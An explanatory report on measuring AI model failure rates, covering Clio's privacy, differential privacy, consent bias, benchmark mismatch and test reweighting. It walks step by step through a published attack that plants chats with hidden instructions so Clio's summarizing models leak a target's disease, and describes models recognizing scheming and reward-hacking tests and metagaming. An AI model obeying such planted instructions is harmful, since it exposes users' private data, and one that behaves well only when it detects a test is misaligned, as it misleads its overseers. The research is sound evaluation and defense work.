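Anthropic tested Clio's privacy by running an automated auditor on 5,000 conversations at successive stages of processing. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. After Clio summarized the conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries did, and all the final cluster descriptions scored at least 4 out of 5 for privacy. In a separate test, the auditor classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly. But Anthropic did not try to cause leaks in this experiment, so it measured only accidental ones.

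Annamalai and colleagues designed an attack that does. The attacker knows a few facts about someone, such as age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker writes a chat that mentions the known facts, so that its embedding will be close to that of the target's chat.
2. Inside it, the attacker hides instructions to the model that writes cluster descriptions, telling it to reveal the disease. Further instructions tell the model that summarizes single chats to leave the text unchanged.
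3. The attacker submits one copy fewer than the minimum cluster size, for example 49 copies for a minimum of 50. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster is just large enough for release. If it doesn't, the system discards the cluster.
4. The attacker searches the published descriptions for the known facts and reads off the disease.

The researchers ran a local copy of Clio, without its final privacy audit, on 1,000 WildChat conversations. They added synthetic medical chats as targets, one at a time, and repeated the experiment with models from four families. The attacker named a disease only if one appeared in a matching description:

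| Models running Clio | Planted chats joined the target's | Attacker named a disease | Named disease was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 46% | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, extraction from up to 65% of chats, matches the result for Qwen, a model Anthropic didn't design Clio's prompts for. The 17% for Claude is better evidence about Anthropic's system. Larger datasets also make the attack harder, because the planted chats are less likely to be grouped with the target's. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the extraction rate was 26% with 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. In that 2% of cases, the attacker still learned the disease with certainty.

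Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's auditor on 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the top privacy score, partly because the auditing model treated age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone. They also wrote a stealthier version of the attack, in which the description appears to concern a paper on COVID-19 and a second disease, which is the target's.

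Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publication. By their account, the company questioned how feasible the attack would be but acknowledged the overall risk, and it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 Anthropic published a threat model that describes planting conversations as possible but far more effort than the reward would justify. The attacker wouldn't know the sampling dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to be selected at random and then get past human review. Anthropic also gave a privacy group at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published clusters. The group linked one cluster to a popular open-source project but identified nobody. It worked from finished clusters, so its failure is weak evidence about whether an attacker who plants chats beforehand would succeed.

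Random sampling is probably the best of these defenses. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000 (an invented rate), an attacker needs to plant about 49,000 chats to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's chat still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, however many chats the attacker plants. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious actors reportedly submit conversations on a huge scale, and that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Both would make planting easier, but the attacker would still need luck to get a chosen person's chat into the sample.

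Planted conversations could also distort the shares. Clio has already uncovered networks of automated accounts, including one that used Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam. If such accounts stay in the sample, an evaluator will give weight to requests that no ordinary user made.

### What differential privacy adds

*Differential privacy* limits what any attacker can learn, including one who plants conversations. It requires a system's output to be almost as likely without a given conversation as with it. Take two datasets, $x$ and $x'$, that differ by one conversation. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible outputs,

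$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one conversation can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.1. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the limit is about 148. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee comes from random noise that the procedure adds, so it doesn't depend on a language model following instructions to omit names.

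*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Google. It resembles Clio but adds noise to the cluster centers and to each cluster's size, and it skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes the most common keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's description from those alone. Because that model receives no text from the conversations, an instruction hidden in a conversation can't reach it directly.

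The cost is a loss of topics. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio it also captured. In this table, the total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the amounts spent on clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list:

| Privacy setting | Total $\varepsilon$ | Topics captured |
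|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to about 300 at the high one. Liu and colleagues couldn't determine which topics disappeared. Small topics seem the most likely, and an evaluator who relied on the output would give the missing topics a weight of zero. The evaluator couldn't detect the loss from the quality of the summaries, since a model judge preferred Urania's to the non-private ones in 62–70% of comparisons.

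Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models, when the attacker named a disease, the answer was correct 100% of the time against Clio, but only 65% of the time against Urania at $\varepsilon = 50$ and 48% at $\varepsilon = 25$. Both values of $\varepsilon$ are too large to give a strong formal guarantee, but the noise still made the attack less accurate.

Most of this loss is avoidable when estimating usage weights. Urania loses topics mainly because noisy clustering places centers badly, and an evaluator with preset categories has no need to cluster. If a classifier gave each of a million conversations one label from a fixed list, adding noise to the counts at $\varepsilon = 1$ would typically change each count by about one conversation. Urania protects only single conversations, which is weaker than protecting everything a person has written. For the stronger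 protection, an evaluator could count at most 100 conversations from any user and add 100 times as much noise. A topic with 1% of the traffic would then have a count of 10,000 and a typical error of about 100. The noise would typically exceed the counts for topics with a few dozen conversations, and the cap would reduce the weight of very heavy users.

Combinations of attributes are harder to measure. *SHIP* (2026), which uses Urania as one of its baselines, observes that most earlier private methods handle each attribute separately. Separate totals for medical questions and for Hindi don't give the share of medical questions asked in Hindi, which an evaluator might need to weight those questions as a stratum.

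Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people asked Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to create or edit pictures.

### Consent and the people who opt out

Permission to analyze conversations in aggregate is different from permission to train a model on them. In 2024 Anthropic relied on a privacy policy that allowed aggregate analysis, although by default the company didn't train its generative models on users' conversations. In its 2026 pilot, the Claude.ai samples came from users of the Free, Pro and Max plans, while the Claude Code sample included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic improve its models with their data.

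Anthropic tells users that employees who study broad patterns with Clio can't see raw conversations. For safety enforcement, however, the company runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the privacy audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

The usage shares in the Clio paper and the ChatGPT study leave out business customers. The Clio paper excluded Team, Enterprise and API traffic. The ChatGPT study covered only consumer accounts and, according to a summary by the United Nations University, also excluded people under 18 and anyone who was not logged in. An evaluator can name these groups and look for other data on them. Opt-outs are harder to correct for because the decision to opt out can depend on what a person wants to discuss.

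If $D(k)$ is the true share of stratum $k$ and $a_k$ is the fraction of its conversations that come from users who allow analysis, the measured share is

$$\hat{D}(k) = \frac{a_k \times D(k)}{\sum_j a_j \times D(j)}$$

The estimated shares are correct if $a_k$ is the same in every stratum, however many people opt out. If $a_k$ varies, the shares are biased, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. In the invented comparison, suppose that users who allow analysis account for 80% of ordinary requests but only 40% of sensitive ones. The estimated sensitive share would then be 1% instead of the true 2%. Because Model A fails mostly on sensitive requests, its estimated failure rate would fall from 0.30% to 0.20%, while Model B's would fall only from 0.57% to 0.54%.

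An evaluator who knew only how much traffic was missing could still bound the error. In this example, 20.8% of requests come from people who opted out. The true share of sensitive requests would be 0.8% if none of those requests were sensitive and 21.6% if all of them were. Models A and B have equal failure rates at a share of 6.25%, which is within that range, so the evaluator can't tell from consenting users' data which model fails less often across all traffic.

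## How curated tests differ from real conversations

An evaluator who knew the exact usage distribution would still need prompts to test a model on, and people who build tests have mostly had aims other than matching real use. A test can differ from real conversations in its subject matter, in the length, clarity and surrounding context of its prompts, and in how easily a model can recognize it as a test.

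Correcting the mix of topics removes only the difference in subject matter. Let $T(k)$ and $D(k)$ be the shares of topic $k$ in the test and in traffic, and let $P_T$ and $P_D$ be the model's failure rates on test prompts and on real prompts about that topic. The test score minus the rate in use is

$$\sum_k \left[T(k) - D(k)\right] \times P_D(c \mid k, M) + \sum_k T(k) \times \left[P_T(c \mid k, M) - P_D(c \mid k, M)\right]$$

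The left-hand sum is the error from testing the wrong mix of topics. The right-hand sum is the error within topics, which arises when test prompts are worded differently from real ones or are recognizable as tests. In the first section's invented comparison, model A fails on 10% of sensitive requests in traffic. If it recognized sensitive test prompts and failed on only 5% of them, an evaluator with perfect topic weights would estimate its overall failure rate at 0.20% instead of 0.30%.

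### Which subjects the tests cover

Researchers compare the subject matter of test questions and real requests by sorting both into the same categories. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* does this with data on Claude.ai use, assigning each of the 100 most common tasks to one or more of six capabilities, such as summarizing or generating text. The researchers then collected the benchmarks cited in seven AI companies' release notes and matched each to the capability it tests most directly. Reviewing work, which means finding faults and suggesting improvements, was relevant to 58.9% of the use within those 100 tasks, but the researchers found no widely used benchmark that explicitly tests it.

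That gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the categories overlap. Correcting errors in existing software counted as both reviewing work and technical assistance, and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes reported bugs in real software, covers at least some of this. Feedback on writing, such as whether an email has the right tone, is a clearer omission.

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares about 6,000 climate questions that people asked chatbots with about 3,100 from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. Another model labeled each question by its topic, what the asker wanted and the kind of answer expected. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among users. Users asked much more about climate policy and the energy transition, which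 barely appear in the benchmark. About 60% of benchmark questions were fact lookups, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing.

The users' questions came from two general chat collections and a specialist climate tool for the French public. All three had similar mixes of topics, so the mismatch is unlikely to be specific to one website. But ClimaQA tests graduate-level science, so a poor match with the public's questions isn't surprising, and the result may not carry over to other fields. The comparison within atmospheric science is more useful to an evaluator. It showed that the benchmark favored fact lookup and short or multiple-choice answers while users wanted paragraphs and lists, a difference that would have remained even if the topics had been matched.

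*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto a US government catalog of occupations. Most of the tasks involve programming. Management accounts for 1.4% of them and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to benchmark builders favoring tasks that are easy to specify and whose results are easy to check.

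However, their reference point is employment, and people don't use AI in proportion to the jobs they hold. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 7.6% of US employment, while programming made up more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025, so the emphasis on programming would look much less lopsided compared with actual use. Employment shares are a reasonable guide to work that agents might take on later, but they would be poor weights for estimating how often today's agents misbehave.

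Safety benchmarks differ from ordinary use on purpose. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers turned each prompt into an embedding and estimated how far the embeddings in one set would have to move to match those in another. The distances ranged from 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and the user messages, and from 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks. The benchmarks therefore differ from each other about as much as they differ from everyday chat, so equally good results on both don't show that a model will do well in deployment. The comparison also doesn't show how well either benchmark matches real misuse, because the user messages are a sample of ordinary requests.

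### Real prompts chosen for difficulty

A test built from real messages can still be unrepresentative of real conversations, depending on which messages are chosen. WildBench and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks from 2024, both consist of real messages selected for difficulty.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from conversations in WildChat. The researchers removed requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, conversations with more than five rounds, and non-English or toxic conversations. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device. They then discarded any remaining tasks that three language models all rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest, keeping the shares of categories such as coding and creative writing close to those in WildChat. After human reviewers removed nonsensical tasks, 1,024 remained.

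These filters would distort a failure rate in several ways. Removing toxic conversations removes many of the requests most likely to elicit forbidden content. The length limits exclude both terse messages and questions about long pasted documents. Keeping one conversation per device gives heavy and occasional users equal weight, even though heavy users receive more replies. Matching the category shares doesn't undo any of this, because the tasks within each category are still the harder ones. WildBench requests average 979 characters, or about 3,400 with earlier turns included, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval, an older benchmark of mostly simple instructions.

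*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how Li, Chiang and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts submitted to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two models' answers. They discarded duplicates, prompts not in English and conversations with more than one turn, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo scored each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, including specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. The researchers kept prompts that scored at least six and belonged to topics with an average score of at least five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

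Drawing two prompts per topic gives a topic with 5,000 prompts the same weight as one with 50. The scoring also favors technical work, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging make up more than 57% of Arena-Hard.

Vague requests are also less likely to be selected, because a prompt counts as specific only if it leaves no ambiguity about the output. Some misconduct probably depends on vagueness, since a model given an unclear request has to request clarification, guess, or answer as if the request were clear. Williams and colleagues track two behaviors that could result: asking for needless confirmation and presenting uncertain information as certain. A test made of well-specified problems might miss much of both. Prompts with spelling mistakes are more likely to remain, since neither benchmark filters for them directly. Uploaded files are hard to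 include even for a developer with private data, as OpenAI's exclusion of attachments showed.

The filtering makes sense if the purpose is to rank models by the quality of their answers, because an easy prompt that every model answers well doesn't help to rank them. Li and colleagues applied their method to WildChat and compared 250 filtered prompts with 250 random ones. On the filtered set, 86.7% of model pairs had scores with non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 75.6% on the random set. The rank correlation with human preferences was 0.92 for the filtered set and 0.46 for the random set.

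Estimating a failure rate requires including the easy prompts, though. If a model misbehaves on 50 of 500 hard prompts and on none of 9,500 easy ones, discarding the easy ones raises its measured failure rate from 0.5% to 10%.

The grading method can further narrow what a test measures. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) rates benchmarks on eight dimensions. Chatbot Arena scores above zero on four and Arena-Hard on only one, although Arena-Hard's prompts came from Chatbot Arena. WildBench prompts include up to four earlier turns, but the grading covers only one reply, using a checklist written for that task, so a model could pass every item and still handle the user's next message badly.

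### How easily a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 could recognize one. They collected *trajectories* (complete records of a conversation or task) from live conversations, existing tests, and simulated conversations in which GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to the beginnings of its own past conversations.

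A separate instance of GPT-5.2 classified each trajectory as ordinary traffic or an evaluation. A monitoring model then checked whether GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly mentioned being in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how the model's work will be overseen or graded.

| Source of trajectories | Detector called it an evaluation | Reasoning voiced awareness | Reasoning showed metagaming |
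|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The scheming tests check for covert misconduct such as sabotage, and the reward-hacking tests check for models that get a good score without properly doing the task. The last four rows are capability tests in software, mathematics and question answering, so no mention of an alignment evaluation is expected there.

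The detector relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The live conversations it misclassified as tests came mostly from users trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with schoolwork.

The detector's results show that GPT-5.2 can recognize a test when asked, but it may not notice one while working. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the detector identified nearly every trajectory as a test, but the model's reasoning showed metagaming in only 1.46%. Recognition also matters less there, since knowing that a problem comes from an exam gives a model little reason to solve it differently. It is a greater concern in tests of honesty or sabotage, where a model could use it to change its behavior and look good.

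The 26.8% rate of voiced awareness in scheming tests depends heavily on the mix of tests and is far above the rate in most of them. About 6,000 of the 10,000 trajectories came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and GPT-5.2 voiced awareness in 43.68% of those. Across the other 14 tests combined, the published rates work out to about 1.8% for voiced awareness and 11% for metagaming, both still roughly 90 to 100 times the rates in live conversations.

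The simulated conversations resemble live ones partly because most of their text came from live ones. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations that contained its own earlier replies. A new model would see another model's replies instead, and their unfamiliar style might reveal the simulation. The results for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring. It voiced awareness of being tested in about 2.7 of every 100,000 replies when continuing GPT-5.2's earlier conversations, compared with 2.2 of every 100,000 live replies.

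Monitors also rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly metagaming affected the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, but below 0.1 in both live and simulated conversations. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another's written reasoning. Removing the cues from a test and checking whether the behavior changes would give better evidence.

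### Rewriting tests to resemble use

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to make 371 role-playing prompts less test-like. Each prompt gives the model a character and a situation, and comes with an honest and a deceptive sample answer. The researchers measured how test-like a prompt was with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that here took the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as its input. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions that were more natural, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The researchers kept the version that the probe scored as most like deployment, or the original if no version scored higher, and manually checked all 371 results.

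Six models then answered the original and rewritten prompts, and judge models labeled each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal. The changes in the number of answers, out of 371, were:

| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +62 | −145 | +83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +49 | −132 | +83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | +117 | −108 | −9 |
| GPT-4.1 | +19 | −87 | +68 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +29 | −84 | +55 |
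| GPT-OSS 20B | +5 | −10 | +5 |

On average, models gave deceptive answers about 25 percentage points less often when the prompts were less test-like. Xiong and colleagues start from the concern that benchmarks make models look more trustworthy than they are, but on these prompts the test-like version made them look less trustworthy. If the effect is real, some tests overstate how often models deceive in ordinary use.

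The rewriting may have changed more than the realism, though. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumors about a co-worker named Emily, and a colleague asks whether she has been missing deadlines. The role calls for a deceptive answer. In the rewritten version, a user who is competing with Emily for a promotion asks how to reinforce negative perceptions of her without being too obvious. The model must now decide whether to help with a smear rather than play a liar, so a refusal makes more sense. Refusals rose sharply for four of the six models, which fits this explanation.

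The rewriting also only partly succeeded. It raised the share of prompts that passed the probe's threshold for resembling deployment from 14.8% to 26.4%, but nearly three-quarters still fell short. The study is good evidence that wording can change how often models give deceptive answers to these role-playing prompts, but weaker evidence that recognizing a test was the cause. A cleaner experiment would keep the role and the question the same and change only the formatting.

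### What stress tests still support

A stress test doesn't have to resemble ordinary use in subject matter or difficulty, but the model shouldn't be able to recognize it as a test. A stress test for sabotage, for example, should show what a model does when it has a real opportunity to cause harm. If the model concludes that the opportunity is fake, good behavior may show only that it can behave well when it expects to be graded. That is closer to Cronbach's maximal performance than to typical behavior.

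Failures are easier to interpret than passes. If a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the response shows that its safeguards can fail, whether or not the model recognized that it was being tested. Role-play is an exception, because the prompt may have asked for the deception that the grader counts as a failure.

Curated tests also let developers compare models on the same prompts. If an old model fails on 8% of a fixed set of self-harm prompts and its successor fails on 2%, the successor handles those prompts better, unless it is only better at detecting the test. Developers can use this result to check whether training fixed a known weakness. They would need separate evidence to show the same improvement in live traffic, since scores on Challenging Prompts often moved in the opposite direction from rates in use.

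*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes a checklist that would make such limits easier to see. Benchmark builders would use it to disclose whether their prompts came from real user logs, researchers, crowdworkers or a language model. They would also name anything that limits how well their results generalize, such as artificial scenarios or missing context about the user, and say whether they tested the model alone or with its safeguards.

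For tests of misconduct, an evaluator could also publish how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested or graded, and report separate failure rates for trajectories with and without such mentions. The two groups would probably contain different prompts, so the difference in failure rates wouldn't measure the effect of awareness. It would still show whether a low overall failure rate came mostly from trajectories that mention a test.

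## Reweighting an existing test set

An evaluator who has a curated test set and an estimate of the usage distribution can combine them without writing new prompts, by giving more weight to the kinds of items that are common in traffic and less to those that are rare. This corrects the error from testing the wrong mix of topics, but not the error from unrepresentative prompts within a topic, because the prompts stay the same.

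### Post-stratification

The simplest method comes from survey research, where a sample often has too many people of one sort. In *post-stratification*, the evaluator sorts the test items into strata, measures the failure rate $\hat{p}_k$ in each stratum, multiplies it by the stratum's estimated share of traffic, and adds up the products:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_k \hat{D}(k) \times \hat{p}_k$$

Suppose a test has 500 sensitive requests and 500 ordinary ones, and sensitive requests make up 2% of traffic. Model A from the first section's invented comparison fails on 50 sensitive items and, in this run, one ordinary item. Its raw failure rate is 5.1%. The post-stratified estimate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.40%. Without the one ordinary failure, the estimate would have been 0.20%. The true rate is 0.30%, and a test with 500 ordinary items can't get closer to it than these two estimates,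 because one ordinary reply changes the result by about 0.2 percentage points.

With $n_k$ test items in stratum $k$ and known traffic shares, the standard error is

$$SE(\hat{r}) = \sqrt{\sum_k D(k)^2 \times \frac{p_k (1 - p_k)}{n_k}}$$

This gives a standard error of 0.14 points for model A and 0.31 for model B. The true gap between the models is 0.27 points, and the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.34, so this test couldn't reliably show which model fails less often in use. Adding sensitive items wouldn't help, since tripling their number leaves model A's standard error at 0.14 points, while tripling the number of ordinary items cuts it to 0.08. Curated test sets usually grow by adding sensitive items, though, because people take little pride in adding easy prompts.

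The traffic shares are estimates too. With two strata, an error in the sensitive share changes the result by that error times the difference between the two failure rates. If the 2% comes from a random sample of 1,000 correctly labeled conversations, its standard error is 0.44 points, which adds an error of 0.44 × (10% − 0.1%), or 0.044 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so model A's total standard error rises only from 0.14 to 0.15 points. But a larger test doesn't reduce the error from the shares. A test 100 times as large would have a standard error of 0.014 points if the shares were exact, and 0.046 points with their uncertainty included.

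That calculation covers only random error. A classifier that mislabels 6% of conversations can produce a much larger error, as in the earlier example, where a 2% share was measured as 7.8%. Even accurate shares go out of date as use changes.

### Weights for individual items

*Importance weighting* gives each test item $x$ its own weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $D$ is the usage distribution and $Q$ is the distribution of test prompts (written $T$ in the earlier formulas). In the example, a sensitive item has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and an ordinary item has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model fails on item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The plain estimate and the *self-normalized* one are

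$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i w_i y_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{r}_{SN} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The two estimates agree here because the weights sum to 1,000, and both match the post-stratified estimate. The self-normalized form also works when the evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant factor. It has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ (Yao and Tikhonov, 2026, *Post-stratified importance sampling*).

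Unequal weights waste part of the test. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, this is 1,000² / (500 × 0.04² + 500 × 1.96²), or about 520, so the 1,000 items give about as much information as 520 prompts drawn at random from traffic. This figure is only a rough guide because it doesn't account for the failures themselves. For model B, 520 random prompts would give a standard error of 0.33 points, close to the actual 0.31. For model A, they would give a standard error of 0.24 points, well above the actual 0.14, because most of model A's failures in use are on sensitive requests, which the test measures precisely.

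Using two weights causes little trouble, but giving every prompt its own weight can make the estimate unreliable. Yao and Tikhonov give an example in which the test items and the target each follow a bell curve around the same center. If the test's variance is half the target's or less, the weights have infinite variance, and the usual guarantee that error shrinks with the square root of the sample size no longer applies. The evaluator may not notice the problem, because a few extreme weights can also dominate the estimated standard error.

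Yao and Tikhonov propose treating the weight as a continuous stratum. They prove that items with the same weight have the same average outcome in the test as in the target. An evaluator can therefore fit a smooth curve of failure rate against weight, estimate how the weights are distributed, and average the curve over that distribution. The method improved accuracy in their simulations and in applications to statistical cross-validation. These gains depend on correct weights, which are usually hard to get in AI evaluation.

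### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Nobody can write down $D(x)$ or $Q(x)$ for a long prompt, but an evaluator can estimate their ratio without knowing either. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of prompts from traffic and from the test, then trains a classifier to estimate $c(x)$, the probability that prompt $x$ came from traffic. The weight is the odds:

$$w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}$$

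In the running example, an ideal classifier would assign a sensitive prompt a probability of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.5), or 3.8%, of having come from traffic. The corresponding odds are 0.04, which is the correct weight. If the two samples differ in size, the evaluator multiplies the odds by the number of test prompts divided by the number of traffic prompts. *Beyond IPS* (2026) applies the equal-sample version to advertising, with a classifier trained to predict which of several ad-selection policies produced an impression.

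A classifier that perfectly separates test prompts from real usage is useless for weighting. It would give every test prompt a near-zero probability of coming from real usage, so the weights would depend on tiny differences between those probabilities. This could easily happen, since the detector that Williams and colleagues used recognized nearly every trajectory from existing tests. That result overstates the problem for a well-chosen test set, because the detector read the model's replies as well as the prompts, and the tests included AIME, which nobody intended to represent ordinary chat. But a classifier trained to produce weights would probably learn the same formatting cues, even if they had no effect on misconduct.

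Restricting the classifier to a few features that plausibly affect behavior, such as topic, language and number of turns, should help. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tried density-ratio weights on several models that flag harmful text. For three of them, including Llama Guard, the weights collapsed to the minimum the method allowed, so every example counted equally. The paper attributes this to having too many feature dimensions for the number of examples. The effective sample size in these cases was about 300, which looks healthy only because uniform weights always give the highest possible value. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also found density ratios hard to learn from raw inputs and had more success with a model's output scores.

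The cost of using fewer features is that the weights can't correct for whatever the evaluator left out.

### Experiments with benchmark scores

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, used weights of this kind to predict how well a model would do on new programming problems. They had two pools of problems, one of 1,140 and one of 992, and for each pool they trained a neural network on embeddings of the prompts to estimate how probable any given prompt was. Each prompt's weight was the ratio of the two probabilities, with extreme weights capped. They then reweighted four CodeLlama models' scores on one pool to predict the models' average scores on the other.

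The scores measured how closely the generated code resembled a reference solution, from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.011. When the researchers replaced their neural networks with Gaussian mixtures, a standard way to model a distribution as a sum of bell curves, the error rose to about 0.3. The prompts and scores were the same, so the choice of density model could ruin the estimate.

The two pools probably had similar average scores to begin with, in which case weighting only reduced the error from about 0.017 to 0.011. Several of the simpler methods in the comparison had average errors of about 0.017. When predicting each pool from the other, they overestimated one by almost exactly as much as they underestimated the other, as an unweighted average would.

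Other researchers have reweighted benchmarks toward different targets. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, adjusted the weights of items in six benchmarks until the scores ranked models in line with a set of pairwise preferences. In experiments with 4,576 models, the new weights could successfully rank models not used to set them. But weights that rank models correctly can still give the wrong failure rates, since doubling every model's rate would leave the ranking unchanged. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses post-stratification for a narrower purpose. The paper rewrites benchmark questions in varied styles, and the rewriting failed more often at some difficulty levels than others, so it sorts the questions into ten difficulty strata and restores the original benchmark's mix of difficulty.

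None of these three studies weighted a test set to reflect live traffic and then compared the result with a rate measured in actual use. A developer with a test set and production logs could make that comparison with little effort.

### How the assumptions fail

Reweighting requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of prompt in traffic also appears in the test. If 5% of traffic involves uploaded files and the test has no files, then $Q(x)$ is zero for those prompts and reweighting can't account for them. Suppose the reweighted failure rate on the other 95% is 0.30%. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.28%, if the model never fails on files, to 5.28%, if it always does. Correct plain weights would average 0.95 instead of 1, which helps reveal the missing coverage. Self-normalizing hides this shortfall because it rescales the weights to average 1.

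Post-stratification also assumes that the test prompts in a stratum fail as often as the real ones. The results published by Williams and colleagues allow a rough check. For several kinds of forbidden content, they report both the failure rate on Challenging Prompts and the rate in live ChatGPT traffic. Dividing the live rate by the test rate gives the share of traffic that would make post-stratification come out right, if all the live failures came from requests like those in the test. If the test prompts were good stand-ins and use were stable, that implied share would stay about the same from one model to the next:

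| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.3% | 0.80% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Harassment | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.29% | 0.30% |
| Hate | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.85% | 0.68% |
| Violence | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.13% | 0.08% |

The implied share is fairly steady for violence but varies almost ninefold for hate. An evaluator who had calibrated the share on GPT-5 would have predicted about 6 hateful replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 39. Some of the variation could come from changes in what users asked for or from chance in the test scores. But Challenging Prompts consists of prompts that some earlier model had failed on, so there was little reason to expect new models' failure rates on it to stay proportional to their failure rates in ordinary use.

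Williams and colleagues used a different method to convert test scores into live rates. For each kind of content, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the test failure rate and the live rate for the three earlier models, then used it to predict the live rate for GPT-5.4. With this method, the live rate need not be proportional to the test rate, but three points are very few for fitting a line with two free parameters. Fitting such a line to the published rates for sexual content gives a downward slope, which means that a higher failure rate on the test predicts a lower one in use. The line predicts roughly 54 replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about half the observed 110.

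User feedback violates the same assumption more obviously, because people are more likely to rate a reply when something has gone wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% based on raw ratings and 83% after correction. Ordinary post-stratification can reduce this gap by correcting for some kinds of interaction attracting more ratings than others, but it can't correct for bad replies attracting more ratings than good ones within the same kind of interaction.

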